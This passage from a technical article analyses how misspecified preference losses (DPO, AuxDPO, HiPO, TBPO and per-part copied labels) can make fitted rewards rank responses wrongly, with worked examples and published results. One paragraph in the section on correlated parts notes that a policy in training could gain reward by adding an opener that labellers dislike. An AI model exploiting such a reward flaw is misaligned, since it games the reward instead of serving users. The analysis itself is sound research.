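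A third term uses the lower of the two safety scores as the score for the whole response. No fixed scores for the reasoning and the answer always add up to this minimum, because improving the answer raises it only when the reasoning is safer. The developer therefore has to decide how to combine the judgements of the parts, even when every judgement is correct.

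## What a wrong model converges to

A model is misspecified if its developer combines the parts wrongly or misreads what labellers compared. As the data grow, the estimate still converges to a fixed value, called the pseudo-true value, which may rank responses correctly or incorrectly.

### The closest wrong model

Let $g$ be the true distribution of the data and $f(y;\theta)$ the model. With enough observations, maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the highest expected log likelihood, which splits into two terms:

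$$\mathbb E_g[\log f(Y;\theta)]=\mathbb E_g[\log g(Y)]-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right does not contain $\theta$, so the best $\theta$ minimizes the KL divergence from the truth. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out when the estimate converges to this value and how its errors behave in large samples. White credits Berk and Huber with earlier, independent work on convergence.

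Reid (2022), in *Topics in Likelihood Inference*, calls the parameter value that a wrong model converges to the "least false" value and gives an example where it is still useful. When an analyst fits an exponential distribution to log-normal data, the fitted mean converges to the true mean, although the shape is wrong. Other features of the fitted distribution are less accurate. If the logarithms of the data are standard normal, the true median is 1, but the fitted median converges to about 1.14.

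With preference data, the fitted ranking can depend on which pairs annotators compare most often, even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose these preferences form a cycle, with 80% of annotators preferring response X to Y, 80% preferring Y to Z, and 80% preferring Z to X. If they compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards converge to a three-way tie. If they compare X with Y ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the rewards converge to 0.57 for X, 0 for Z and −0.57 for Y. X then ranks above Z, although 80% of annotators prefer Z to X. Comparing Y with Z most often gives the order Y, X, Z instead, and comparing Z with X most often gives Z, Y, X.

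### One divergence per component

For a composite likelihood, the pseudo-true value minimises a weighted sum of divergences, one for each component:

$$\mathrm{CKL}(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathbb E_g\big[\log g_k(Y)-\log f_k(Y;\theta)\big],$$

where $g_k$ and $f_k$ are the true and modelled probabilities for component $k$. Varin and Vidoni defined this composite KL divergence in 2005. Xu and Reid (2011), in *On the robustness of maximum composite likelihood estimate*, proved that the estimate converges to its minimiser and listed the conditions.

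Components that are easy to fit separately may still conflict with each other. *Reliable inference for complex models by discriminative composite likelihood estimation* (2015) therefore calls a composite likelihood misspecified when no single parameter value makes every component correct. This can happen when labels come from two sources. Suppose one judge prefers reasoning step $i$ to step $j$ 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, but the loss uses one reward for both. With equal weights, the fitted probability is the average, 75%. If the second judge instead prefers $i$ only 30% of the time, equal weights give 60% and $i$ ranks first. Giving the second judge three times the weight lowers the fitted probability to 45%, and $j$ ranks first.

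A comparison that isn't among the components costs nothing, however badly the model predicts it. Consider two responses, E and F, of two sentences each. These invented figures describe what labellers choose and what the model would need to match them:

| What labellers compare | Share preferring E | Margin that matches |
|---|---|---|
| First sentences only | 88% | 2 |
| Second sentences only | 27% | −1 |
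| Whole responses | 27% | −1 |

Perhaps E's second sentence contains an error that ruins the whole response. A per-part loss on the sentence labels fits them perfectly, with margins of 2 and −1 and a composite divergence of zero. But the margins add up to 1, so the total ranks E above F, and most people who read both responses disagree.

Adding the whole-response comparison as a third component, with the same weight as the others, makes the composite likelihood misspecified, because no pair of values for the two sentence margins can match all three rows. The total margin still converges to −0.48, which gives the right order, as does any weight above about 0.32 on the whole-response component. In this example, the correctly specified loss gives the wrong order because it omits the whole-response comparison, which is what the developer cares about.

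Some sets of components could not all be true of any data. Reid and Varin (2012), in *Composite Likelihood*, give an example with yes-or-no outcomes, where each pair has the model

$$P(y_j,y_k)\propto\exp(\beta y_j+\beta y_k+\theta_{jk}y_jy_k)$$

and its own $\theta_{jk}$. Take $\beta=0$. If $\theta_{12}=0$, the first outcome is a yes half the time. If $\theta_{13}=\log 3$, the same outcome is a yes two-thirds of the time. Varin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the estimate means anything when no joint distribution lies behind the components, although it still converges to the minimiser of the composite divergence. A per-part loss with one separate verdict per component avoids this problem, since independent verdicts with the modelled probabilities always form a valid joint distribution.

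*On specification tests for composite likelihood inference* (Huang, Ning and colleagues, 2015) presents tests for wrong components. When a component is correct, its average squared score equals the average curvature of its log likelihood, and the tests measure the difference between the two. For a Bradley–Terry comparison with outcome $v$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and fitted probability $q$, this amounts to checking whether $(v-q)^2$ averages $q(1-q)$.

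Such a test would miss both failures above. In the cycle with equal counts, every fitted probability is 0.5, so $(v-q)^2$ and $q(1-q)$ are both always 0.25, even though each probability is off by 0.3. In the sentence example, the components are correct. The most general version of the test is also hard to use on large models, because it compares $p(p+1)/2$ quantities for a model with $p$ parameters. Huang and colleagues find that it has little power when $p$ is large, and a neural network has millions or billions of weights.

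### DPO as a projection

Comparing whole responses does not guarantee the right order either. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a real language model cannot, because the same weights determine its probabilities for every prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO does when this assumption fails.

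Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward is $r^*$ and labellers compare responses $a$ and $a'$ to prompt $x$ $n_{x,a,a'}$ times, Gopalan and colleagues prove that the reward DPO converges to is

$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{x,a,a'}n_{x,a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}_{x,a,a'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{x,a,a'}\big),$$

where $p^*$ and $p^r$ are the Bradley–Terry probabilities under the true and fitted rewards. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, DPO finds it. Otherwise the result depends on how often labellers compared each pair. The formula is a composite KL divergence with one component per pair of responses and the counts as weights, although the paper does not use that term.

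Their counterexample has a single prompt and three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The second response is therefore the best and the third the worst. The policy has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}\,\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big).$$

The policy starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability 1/3. Raising $\theta$ moves probability from response 2 to response 1. The implicit reward gaps are $2\beta\theta$ for response 1 over 2, $\beta\theta$ for 1 over 3, and $-\beta\theta$ for 2 over 3. Response 3 always ranks in the middle, so the policy can represent the orders $2 \succ 3 \succ 1$ and $1 \succ 3 \succ 2$, but not the true order, $2 \succ 1 \succ 3$.

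Responses 1 and 3 have a true gap of 1. If nearly all the comparisons involve those two, DPO matches that gap by setting $\beta\theta$ close to 1. This also puts response 1 about 2 points above response 2, when it should be 1 point below. The next table shows the result for different mixes of data. The last column gives the average true reward of the policy's responses with $\beta=1$. The starting policy averages 2.

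| Comparisons (1 v 2 : 1 v 3 : 2 v 3) | Gap, 1 over 2 (true −1) | Gap, 1 over 3 (true 1) | Gap, 2 over 3 (true 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.85 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1.90 |
| 0 : 1 : 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.85 |

With equal counts, the policy gets only responses 1 and 3 in the wrong order, and it still favours the best response. With the other two mixes, it favours the second-best response and earns less than it did before training. The switch happens when

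$$n_{13}>2n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

This condition comes from the slope of the expected loss at $\theta=0$. If labellers compare the other two pairs equally often, training reverses the policy when they compare 1 with 3 more than about 3.7 times as often as either of those pairs. At the exact threshold, training doesn't move the policy.

The calculation already assumes unlimited labels from a true Bradley–Terry model and a perfect optimiser, so more data would not help. The starting policy also gives every response a non-negligible probability. For comparison, a two-stage method given the true rewards and optimising the same one-parameter policy with $\beta=1$ would reach an average reward of 2.42.

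A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Real models usually have far more weights than training pairs, so they may be able to fit every pair in the data. Gopalan and colleagues compare the number of weights with the number of all possible prompts and responses, which is vastly larger. The theorem describes the limit in which labellers have compared a great many of these. Nobody seems to have measured how much of DPO's error in practice comes from this source. The example does show that keeping a per-part loss close to DPO does not guarantee a correct ordering. Splitting responses also changes the counts, because a common phrase is compared far more often than a rare but decisive one.

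### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from the two-stage method, which depends only on certain combinations of rewards when the policy is close to its starting point. In the example, that combination is the gap between the rewards for responses 1 and 2, because changing $\theta$ shifts probability between those two responses. Adding 5 points to both rewards would not change the resulting policy.

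AuxDPO gives each response in the loss an extra reward, $\delta$, trained jointly with the policy. It restricts $\delta$ to changes that leave the two-stage policy unchanged, to a first approximation. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must have the same $\delta$, while response 3 can have its own. Setting $\beta\theta=-0.5$, with $\delta=1.5$ for responses 1 and 2 and $\delta=0$ for response 3, gives gaps of −1, 1 and 2. All three are correct, so the pair counts no longer matter, as long as labellers compare at least two of the three pairs. If they compare only 1 with 3, any $\theta$ fits the data equally well with a suitable $\delta$.

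Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO finds the best policy, up to a small error, when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. The example uses $\beta=1$, which is too small for this result to apply. AuxDPO would give $\theta=-0.5$ and an average reward of 2.20, which is higher than DPO's on every mix in the table but below the optimum of 2.42.

The experiments used two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a set of questions from many academic subjects, and RewardBench 2 is a set of preference pairs. Some models trained on part of the benchmark itself and others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. A model counted as correct on a pair if it gave the better response the higher log probability. Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO.

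| Model | MMLU-Pro, trained on it | MMLU-Pro, trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, trained on it | RewardBench 2, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison, and IPO, another DPO variant, beat AuxDPO in one (Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback). AuxDPO also beat DPO on written answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on it with AuxDPO. On law questions, DPO lowered the model's accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%.

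These results are less closely tied to the theory. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO had a significant advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the idea that it compensates for a restricted policy. But the reversal in their example came from how often each pair appeared, and they did not vary that frequency in these experiments.

In full fine-tuning, the restriction on $\delta$ has one equation per trainable weight but only two unknowns per training pair. With billions of weights and far fewer pairs, $\delta=0$ may well be the only solution, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, the method replaces the exact restriction with a penalty on each batch, so $\delta$ can still be nonzero. Some of the improvement may come from that relaxation rather than from the mechanism in the theorem.

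### Does assuming less make an estimate more robust?

Supporters of composite likelihood often argue that it copes better with wrong models because it assumes less. Lindsay, Yi and Sun made this case in 2011, and it holds when the components are right and only the dependence between them is wrong. There are three cases:

| Full model | Components | Maximum likelihood converges to | Composite likelihood converges to |
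|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | the true value | the true value |
| wrong | right | a pseudo-true value | the true value |
| wrong | wrong | a pseudo-true value | a pseudo-true value, often a different one |

Reid and Varin illustrate the middle row with three quantities. The first two are normally distributed, and the third is their sum, plus $b$ times their product, plus noise. An analyst who treats all three as jointly normal excludes the product term and so estimates $b$ as zero. Modeling only the third quantity given the other two yields a consistent estimate of $b$ and doesn't require a model of the first two.

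The benefit can also be negligible. In another example, every smaller set of variables has an exactly normal joint distribution, but the full set does not. The pairwise estimate is almost identical to the estimate from the wrong full model.

This kind of robustness does not extend to faulty data, such as mislabelled pairs. *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation* (2026) treats contaminated data as a separate problem.

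For preference losses, the argument for robustness applies only when labellers judge the parts themselves. In the usual statistical setting, the full model implies the components, so using the components requires no extra assumptions. A Bradley–Terry model of whole responses implies nothing about which sentence or token people would prefer, so replacing it with a model of parts adds assumptions. Copying the response's label to each part adds another.

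### Where the full likelihood is more robust

The last row of the table doesn't show which method does worse when the components are wrong. Ogden (2016) proved in *A Caveat on the Robustness of Composite Likelihood Estimators* that composite likelihood can do worse than full likelihood, even though wrong components imply a wrong full model.

Ogden's model has groups of observations with something in common, such as the $m$ yes-or-no verdicts that each of $r$ annotators gives on whether a reasoning step is correct. Annotator $i$ says yes with probability $\sigma(\alpha+\beta x_i+\tau u_i)$, where $x_i$ is a known characteristic of the annotator, $\beta$ is its effect (unrelated to DPO's $\beta$), $u_i$ is the annotator's leniency, and $\tau$ sets how much leniency varies. The analyst assumes that leniency is normally distributed, but it is actually skewed.

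The full likelihood uses all $m$ verdicts from an annotator together. As $m$ grows, these verdicts determine the annotator's true level almost exactly, so the assumed distribution hardly matters. The problem then becomes an ordinary regression on known levels, where least squares gives the right coefficients whatever the shape of the errors. Ogden proves that the maximum likelihood estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ converge to the true values as $r$ and $m$ both grow.

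A pairwise likelihood uses two verdicts at a time. Two verdicts give little information about how lenient an annotator is, so each pair's likelihood relies on the assumed distribution of leniency. Collecting more verdicts from each annotator adds pairs, but every pair still relies on that assumption. Ogden proves that the pairwise estimate converges to the value that maximum likelihood would converge to if every annotator had supplied only two verdicts. The same holds for groups of any fixed size, with that size in place of two, and in most cases the limiting value is wrong.

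When leniency was skewed, most of the error fell on the intercept $\alpha$, which describes overall leniency. Estimates of the slope $\beta$ converged to between 0.99 and 1.01 when its true value was 1. Reward gaps behave more like slopes than intercepts, so this particular mistake might do a reward model little harm.

Another mistake affects slopes too. Ogden (2014), in *Robustness properties of marginal composite likelihood estimators*, uses a normal curve in place of the logistic function and lets the analyst assume the wrong spread of leniency. If the components are single verdicts, the limit has a simple formula: every coefficient comes out multiplied by

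$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\text{assumed variance}}{1+\text{true variance}}}.$$

In Ogden's example, the true intercept is 0.5, the slope is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 1 gets an intercept of 0.63 and a slope of 1.26, however many verdicts each annotator gives. Both are 1.26 times their true values, so their order is preserved. The order can change if annotators disagree more about some responses than others. Suppose responses G and H beat a baseline by average gaps of 1 and 1.5, with standard deviations between annotators of 0.5 and 2. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both, the fitted gaps are 1.26 and 0.95, which wrongly ranks G above H.

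Composite likelihood does better when there is little information about each group. Ogden also studied data in which each observation involves one item from each of two sets, much as a verdict involves an annotator and a response. The full likelihood was too hard to compute, so Ogden compared the pairwise method with the Laplace approximation, a standard way to approximate the full likelihood. The pairwise method had the smaller error with 2 items in each set. Increasing each set to 50 items left its error unchanged but greatly reduced the error of the Laplace approximation. Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per response but thousands of verdicts per annotator, so they have features of both cases.

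Ogden's theorems don't directly cover preference losses, but cutting a response into more segments has a similar effect, because every extra label depends on the same assumption about how labellers value what might come next. With the weights from the delivery game, each cut adds an error proportional to the value of the position at that cut, so a response in ten segments has nine such errors and a complete response has none.

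## Whole-response labels copied to every part

We can calculate how copying a whole-response label to every part affects the fitted rewards under favourable assumptions. Labellers compare whole responses, each part contributes a margin $d_t$, and the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\sum_t d_t)$. The model can give each part whatever margin fits best, and the number of labels is unlimited. Unless a source is named, the results below are calculations from these assumptions, not published theorems.

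### What each part's margin converges to

The per-part loss treats the copied label as a verdict on part $t$. Take all the pairs of responses that contain the same comparison of parts, and let $p_t$ be the share in which the first response wins. As with the 73 annotators out of 100, the fitted margin converges to the log odds of that share:

$$m_t^*=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},\qquad p_t=\mathbb E\Big[\sigma\Big(d_t+\sum_{k\neq t}d_k\Big)\,\Big|\,\text{part }t\Big].$$

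This is the log odds of winning given that part alone, averaged over the possible contents of the rest of the response. It matches Pukdee and colleagues' result on what a Bradley–Terry loss recovers, applied to parts instead of complete responses.

The label depends partly on the rest of the response, which a loss computed on one part leaves out. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such omitted influences hidden context, and proves that Bradley–Terry training then ranks the alternatives by Borda count, which is roughly each one's average win rate against the others. A part can have a high average win rate because it is good or because it tends to appear in good responses. Even when only the first reason applies, the fitted margins can be wrong.

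### Independent parts

Suppose every response has five parts: a calculation and four points of presentation. For each pair of responses, independent coin flips decide which one does better on each part. Doing better on the calculation is worth a margin of 3, and doing better on a point of presentation is worth 1.

If a response wins one particular point of presentation and also wins the calculation, its total margin is 7, 5, 3 or 1, depending on the other three points, and its average chance of winning is 0.946. If it wins that point but loses the calculation, its total margin is 1, −1, −3 or −5, and its average chance is 0.211. The two cases are equally likely, so $p_t$ for that point is the average of the two chances, 0.578. The same method gives the figure for the calculation.

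| Part | True margin | Chance of winning, given a win on this part | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point of presentation | 1 | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| Calculation | 3 | 0.868 | 1.88 |

A response that wins all four points of presentation but loses the calculation has a true total of $4-3=1$, so 73% of labellers prefer it. Its fitted total is $4(0.316)-1.880=-0.61$, which implies that only 35% do. The fit reverses the preference even with infinitely many labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A summed-margin loss on the same data recovers margins of 1 and 3.

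The fitted margins get the order wrong only for this pattern, which occurs in 1 pair out of 16. In effect, the model has learned that the response that wins on the calculation wins the comparison. It would predict 86.8% of new labels correctly, while the true rewards would predict 89.6%. A developer could easily attribute such a small difference to noisy labellers.

### Omitted covariates

The reversal comes from a known property of logistic regression. Each part is a covariate, a variable that helps predict the outcome. A summed-margin loss fits one regression with all the covariates, while a per-part loss with copied labels fits a separate regression for each part and leaves out the others. In logistic regression, leaving out independent covariates shrinks the remaining coefficients towards zero, though it would not bias them in ordinary linear regression.

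Cramer (2005) traces the history of this result in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*. Lee mentioned it in an aside in 1982, and Yatchew and Griliches gave the first straightforward derivation in 1985. The closest primary source to the five-part example is a 1984 paper on randomized trials by Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi. Randomization makes the treatment independent of the omitted covariates, much as the coin flips make the parts independent.

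The derivation assumes that a response wins when a hidden score, its total margin plus random noise, is above zero. A part left out of the regression still affects the label, so its variation becomes extra noise. Logistic regression assumes a fixed amount of noise, so it can represent a noisier label only with a smaller coefficient. Neuhaus and Jewell (1991) show in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* that the direction of the bias depends only on the shape of the curve that turns scores into probabilities.

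The shrinkage can be large. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, describes a trial in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10, while another patient characteristic, spread evenly from −10 to 10, adds to the log odds. If the analyst leaves that characteristic out, the estimated odds ratio falls to about 1.6, no matter how large the trial is.

Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive a simple approximation for omitted covariates that are normally distributed and independent of the fitted one. In the notation used here it is

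$$m_t^*\approx\frac{d_t}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,V_t}},$$

where $V_t$ is the variance of the total margin from all the other parts. A point of presentation leaves out three other points and the calculation, so $V_t=3+9=12$. The calculation leaves out only the four points, so $V_t=4$. The formula predicts fitted margins of 0.44 and 1.94, and a total of −0.18 for the response that should score 1. It gets the reversal right but understates it.

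Cramer's simulations suggest why. Cramer omitted a variable with the same variance as the noise, which should have reduced the remaining coefficient from 1 to 0.70. The coefficient fell to 0.66 when the omitted variable was normally distributed and to 0.61 when it took only two values. The omitted calculation in the five-part example also takes only two values.

The formula also implies that the estimate for a part with a large margin shrinks less than the estimate for a part with a small margin, because its regression leaves out less variation. Copied labels therefore overstate the importance of large-margin parts relative to small-margin ones.

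Another of Cramer's findings helps explain why the problem is hard to notice. Dropping a variable reduced the coefficient of the remaining one by a third but left its average effect on the predicted probability at 0.129. A part's fitted margin can therefore correctly describe how the chance of winning changes with that part, averaged over everything else. The error appears when someone adds several of these margins and treats the sum as the log odds for a whole response.

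### Correlated parts

The parts of real responses are rarely independent. Suppose some responses begin with an opener that labellers find slightly annoying, such as "Great question!". The opener is worth −1 and a correct answer is worth 3. In every pair, only one response has the opener and only one has the correct answer. In 90% of pairs these are the same response, perhaps because the better of two language models uses the opener more often.

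When the opener and the correct answer appear together, that response has a total margin of 2. When they are on opposite sides, the response with the opener has a margin of −4. The chance that it wins is therefore

$$0.9\,\sigma(2)+0.1\,\sigma(-4)=0.795,$$

and the log odds are 1.35. The per-part loss rewards an opener that labellers dislike. The correct answer gets a fitted margin of 2.10 instead of 3.

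| Comparison | True margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Opener and correct answer, against neither | 2 | 3.45 |
| Opener and wrong answer, against correct answer alone | −4 | −0.75 |
| Opener and correct answer, against correct answer alone | −1 | 1.35 |

The training data contain only the comparisons in the first two rows, and the fitted margins order both correctly, so a test on new pairs from the same source would find no ranking errors. The mistake appears only when two responses have equally good answers. In that case, a policy in training can collect extra reward by adding the opener.

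A summed-margin loss recovers the opener's margin of −1 and the answer's margin of 3, because the two kinds of pair provide two equations. One kind gives the sum of the margins, which is 2, and the other gives the opener's margin minus the answer's, which is −4. If the opener always came with the correct answer, the data would determine only the sum.

The association does not have to be strong to cause the error, because the opener's fitted margin becomes positive once the opener accompanies the correct answer in more than about 56% of pairs. Matthews and Badi's general formula, which also covers correlated covariates, first adds to each coefficient the part of the omitted effect that the fitted covariate can predict, then shrinks the result. For the opener, the addition is $0.8\times3=2.4$, which outweighs its own coefficient of −1.

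The value 1.35 is correct as a forecast, because responses with the opener win about 79% of the time. It can be wrong as an estimate of the effect of adding the opener. If a single language model wrote all the responses, forcing it to begin with the opener would improve its answers, because it would continue as it usually does after that opener. But forcing the opener "Great question!" on the worse of two models would not improve that model's answers.

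*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes earlier reward models for reasoning steps that are trained by copying the correctness of the final answer to every step, so they learn to predict from a partial solution whether the whole will succeed. *FreePRM* (2025) warns that labels derived only from final outcomes are noisy and can make training less stable. A model trained this way is given all the earlier steps, so its predictions average only over the possible later steps. But these predictions all concern the same final result, so adding them up would count the same evidence several times.

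### When the order survives

Copied labels give the right order under a few conditions. The simplest is that only one part contributes to the total margin. There is then no variation in the rest of the response to average over, so $p_t=\sigma(d_t)$ and the fitted margin is exactly right. Responses A and B in the Australian example meet this condition because they differ only in the population figure. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* reports the same result in simulations for medical research, where the shrinkage disappeared when the omitted variable had no effect on the outcome.

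A single difference in the text isn't always enough, because an early difference can change the value of later sentences even when they are identical, as with B and C. The condition also has to hold for most of the pairs that contain the part, since the fitted margin depends on all of them.

Order also survives when the parts are independent and equally important, because every margin, and therefore every total, shrinks by the same factor. This is approximately true when there are many independent parts and none accounts for much of the variation, since $V_t$ is then nearly the same for all of them. The style of a long essay might fit this description, but a mathematical solution in which one wrong digit ruins the result fits it poorly.

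Small margins help as well. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, $\sigma(u)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac u4$. If the other parts are independent of part $t$ and their margins average zero, then

$$p_t\approx\frac12+\frac{d_t}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_t^*\approx d_t.$$

For symmetrically distributed margins, the next term in the expansion multiplies $d_t$ by $1-V_t/4$. This matches Gail and colleagues' small-effect approximation, which fails badly when effects are large. In one of Matthews and Badi's simulations, a coefficient of 0.5 shrank to 0.21, while the approximation gave −0.97.

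The five-part example shows how small the margins have to be. The next table gives the totals, as all the margins are scaled together, for the response that wins on the four points of presentation and loses on the calculation.

| Margin for each point | Margin for the calculation | True total | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
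| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | −0.61 |

The order reverses at ordinary levels of disagreement between labellers. If the margins were about 0.57 and 1.7, which is past the point of reversal, two labellers in this example would agree as often as InstructGPT's labellers did.

Replacing human labellers with a consistent reward model removes noise from the labels but increases the distortion from copying them. If the response with the higher true total always won, as it would if a fixed reward model supplied the labels, the fitted margins would be 0.25 for each point and 2.71 for the calculation, and the total would be −1.70.

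Small margins do not remove the error caused by correlated parts. Where the curve is nearly straight, the fitted margin for part $t$ is approximately $d_t$ plus the average margin of the other parts in the responses where part $t$ appears. Scaling all the margins down shrinks both terms by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With margins a tenth of their original size, the opener's fitted margin is 0.14, when it should be −0.1.

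### HiPO

*HiPO* copies the whole-response label to each part of the response. Its loss is a weighted sum of four DPO losses, one each for a restatement of the question, the reasoning, the answer and the whole response. The three segments come from the same source response and probably share its quality, so they are likely to be strongly correlated.

A whole-response term with enough weight limits the harm from copying the label to every part. In the five-part example with independent parts, it restores the correct order once its weight is more than about 2.5 times the weight of each part. HiPO gives it less weight than that. The whole response gets 0.10 in the first two of HiPO's three training stages and 0.25 in the last, when the restatement gets 0.35 and the reasoning 0.30. The threshold would differ for real segments, and nobody seems to have measured it.

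After the last stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.7% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.2% after DPO and 49.5% before training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.7% after the last stage, 43.9% after DPO and 45.0% before training. The Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76.2% to 90.1%, but the Llama model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell from 7.3% to 0.7%.

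The comparison does not isolate the effect of the per-segment loss because the DPO baseline trained on the original Stack Exchange answers, while HiPO trained on versions that GPT-4.1 had rewritten. The better structure of those versions could explain some of the gain. Training on the answer segment alone lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points for Qwen and about 2.1 for Llama, while training on the restatement alone raised Qwen's average by 4.5 points. The restatements in a pair follow the same prompt, but the answers follow different reasoning, which makes the label harder to interpret for the answers. This may have contributed to the drop.

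### A Bradley–Terry model for every token

Nguyen and colleagues make the most developed attempt to justify using whole-response labels to compare tokens, with a method called token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO). In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's logistic loss with a family of losses for estimating probability ratios. They compare whole responses, and TBPO extends their approach to each token position.

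At position $t$, let $s^w_t$ be the prompt and the winning response so far, and $s^l_t$ the same for the losing response. TBPO assumes that

$$P\big(y^w_t\succ y^l_t\mid s^w_t,s^l_t\big)=\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y^w_t)-S(s^l_t,y^l_t)\big),$$

where $S$ scores a token after a particular prefix. In the version called TBPO-Q, $S$ is the token's expected total reward under the reference model, and in TBPO-A it is the token's advantage. TBPO pairs the tokens by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. An error in the last lines of the longer response therefore gets no comparison of its own.

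These comparisons differ from the earlier examples because the model sees everything that precedes each token. The copied label at position $t$ gives the odds of winning after the first $t$ parts of both responses, so only the parts still to come are averaged over. Return to the response that loses the calculation and wins the four points of presentation, and suppose the calculation comes first. Its log odds of winning after each part are

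$$-1.88,\quad -1.32,\quad -0.71,\quad 0,\quad 1.$$

The last number is the true total, but adding all five gives −2.91 because the lost calculation affects each of the first four. Each part's contribution is the log odds after it minus the log odds before it. The contributions are −1.88, 0.56, 0.61, 0.71 and 1, which add up to 1.

### The state correction

TBPO makes an adjustment of this kind with its prefix correction, a weight called $w_t$. For TBPO-Q it is

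$$w_t=\frac{Z(s^l_t)}{Z(s^w_t)},\qquad Z(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\big],$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward. With $\rho_t$ as before for a token's term in the DPO implicit reward, the margin inside the loss becomes

$$m_t=\rho^w_t-\rho^l_t+\beta\log Z(s^w_t)-\beta\log Z(s^l_t).$$

If the winning response is already ahead, the terms with $Z$ account for its lead, and the token scores need to account for only the rest. A small network on top of the language model estimates $\log Z$. TBPO-A replaces $Z$ with KL divergences, which it estimates from the probabilities that the reference model and the current policy give to a token.

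The adjustment differs from the exact subtraction in the worked example. $Z$ is an exponential average that gives most of its weight to the best next tokens, particularly when $\beta$ is small. Nguyen and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$. TBPO's ideal policy has the same form as the one in *GPO*'s theorem, so it leaves the same errors in whole-response totals.

TBPO's default loss isn't logistic either. With the published settings it simplifies to

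$$\tfrac14\big(e^{-m_t}-m_t-1\big).$$

If a share $p$ of the labels favours one side, this loss, like the logistic loss, has its minimum at the log odds of $p$, so the analysis of copied labels still applies. When labels never conflict, the logistic loss levels off at zero as the margin grows, but this loss keeps falling by about a quarter for each additional unit of margin. Only the limits of the model and the training time then restrain the margins.

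### The product formula

Nguyen and colleagues connect the tokens to whole responses with a product:

$$P\big(y^w_{\le t}\succ y^l_{\le t}\mid x\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}P\big(y^w_i\succ y^l_i\mid s^w_i,s^l_i\big).$$

The proof of their main theorem applies the same formula to the opposite outcome, but the two resulting probabilities don't add up to one. If both responses have two tokens and the tokens are equally good at each position, each comparison has a probability of 1/2, so the formula gives each response a 1/4 chance of being preferred. These chances add up to 1/2, and with ten such positions the total falls to 1/512.

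The product is the probability that one response wins every position, as in the earlier calculation of unanimous verdicts. The missing probability is that of split verdicts, in which each response wins some positions. A labeller comparing two complete responses can prefer one without judging its token better at every position.

This flaw does limited harm to the theorem, because the proof uses only the ratio of the two products. That ratio equals $e^{\sum_t m_t}$, the odds given a unanimous result. Multiplying correct odds for each token is valid arithmetic even if the product is not the probability of a preference.

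The more serious gap is in the step that turns the theory into a computable loss. The theory averages over preferences between prefixes, as the token-level model would generate them. The proof replaces that average with one over labelled pairs of complete responses, which applies the whole-response label at every position. This replacement is exact only if preferences between whole responses follow the token-level model.

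If the labels follow $\sigma(\sum_t d_t)$ instead, the two averages differ. Suppose the population figure after each of the opening sentences about Canberra and Sydney is correct half the time. The expected totals are then 2.5 and 0.5, so the log odds are 2 under the token-level model. The copied labels give 1.83, because the logistic function is applied before averaging. The difference is small here, and the copied labels still rank the two sentences correctly, but the difference would grow if the later parts of the responses varied more.

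### What the theorem assumes

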